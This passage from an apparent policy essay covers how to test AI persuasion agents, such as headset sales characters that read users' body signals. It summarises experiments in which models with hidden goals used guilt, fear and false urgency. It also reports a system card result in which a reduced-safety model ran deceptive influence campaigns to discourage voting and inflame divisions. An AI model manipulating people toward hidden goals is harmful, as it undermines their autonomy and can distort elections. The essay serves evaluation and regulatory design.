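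Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on that model show why counting manipulative tactics isn't enough. The researchers gave one version of the model a hidden goal and told it to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. They gave another version the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive people. A control group read biased information cards instead of talking to AI. On public policy, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's minds, and both did better than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion.

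The results also varied by topic and country. The model had its largest effects on investment choices and its smallest on choices between health supplements, where one version strengthened people's views less than the cards did. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. A test of a showroom character in one country, or with one product, may therefore be a poor guide to its effect elsewhere or with other products.

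The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with Oxford researchers on the comparison between AI and elite debaters, which measured donations of real money as well as opinions. Other tests use a simulated target. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model tries to get money out of another. Fan and colleagues later adapted it for human participants.

Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign. The most serious level in its rules describes a model that can carry out a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships with its targets, and gradually change their beliefs without their noticing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a version of the model with reduced safety training ran campaigns on invented social media platforms for several weeks of simulated time. It scored 29.5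 out of 32 at discouraging people from voting and 28.5 at inflaming social divisions. These scores fell in the range for the most serious level, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model scored near the maximum and Claude simulated its targets.

All of these tests use text, and Akbulut and colleagues leave audio, video and highly personalised techniques to future research. The tests also evaluate a model, while much of the risk from a headset character comes from what an app's developer adds to the model, such as eye tracking, a sales target and a friendly face. A model could therefore pass all of them and still be used for the character in the car showroom.

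### Deceiving participants

A trial of hidden sensing has to withhold some information from participants. Wei and colleagues did not disclose the use of body signals during the first two conversations, but they kept to everyday topics instead of personal health or money, let people stop at any time, and explained everything at the end. A university ethics committee approved the plan. Akbulut and colleagues invented charities, investment funds and food supplements, then made participants watch an explanation and pass a quiz on it so that nobody left believing these were real.

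The showroom trial could hide less from participants. They would agree at the start that the headset records their eyes, that researchers might use the recording in another participant's conversation, and that they won't learn the full purpose of the study until the end. This might make some people suspicious, but it would affect every arm equally.

Deciding when to tell participants about the hidden influence is harder. Researchers can't measure how long it would have lasted if they explain it on the first day, but waiting until the four-week follow-up leaves people with an opinion they might reject if they knew how they had formed it. That delay seems acceptable for an opinion about headphones, provided that the agent says only true things and nobody has paid for a pair yet. It would be much harder to defend for an opinion about vaccines or a loan. Anyone who misses the follow-up should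 still get the explanation by email.

Researchers can't ethically try to exploit children or people in distress, so a trial will probably understate the danger to those most at risk. For these groups, replay and simulated users are the only acceptable tests, despite their weaknesses.

### Who should test, and what should block a release

A university or a public body such as the AI Security Institute should run the large trial, because a company that sells persuasive characters has a reason to design one that finds nothing. Replay is cheap enough for developers to run before every update, and the headset maker or an independent auditor could repeat it on a sample of apps.

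Outside testers would need to run the exact version of the agent that customers get and feed it sensor readings they choose. They would also need the agent's instructions, its logs and the goal of any training. Test visits to the showroom need no such access, but each one yields a handful of replies instead of thousands. Companies will object that their prompts are trade secrets, but a confidentiality agreement can protect those secrets, as it does with financial auditors.

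The large trial is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a particular app. Suppose 26% of people made a purchase with real signals and 26% did with sham signals, with 332 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +7 percentage points, so the real signals might still raise the purchase rate by several points. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 3,700 people per group, and few developers would pay for that before every update.

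A better rule would block a release if replay shows that body signals change a sales pitch or political argument when the user hasn't agreed to that use, regardless of the size of the effect on sales. A developer whose agent fails can fix the problem by removing the readings from the prompt. An agent that presses harder when the signals suggest distress should fail even if the user has agreed to the sensing.

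The rule should also specify what happens if the result is unclear. Anthropic released its model after an inconclusive result, but it could point out that the finished version refuses to run influence campaigns. The developer of a sales character can't make that argument, because the character is designed to persuade customers. If testers can't tell whether the character's pitch depends on body signals, the developer should have to turn off its access to them until testers can.
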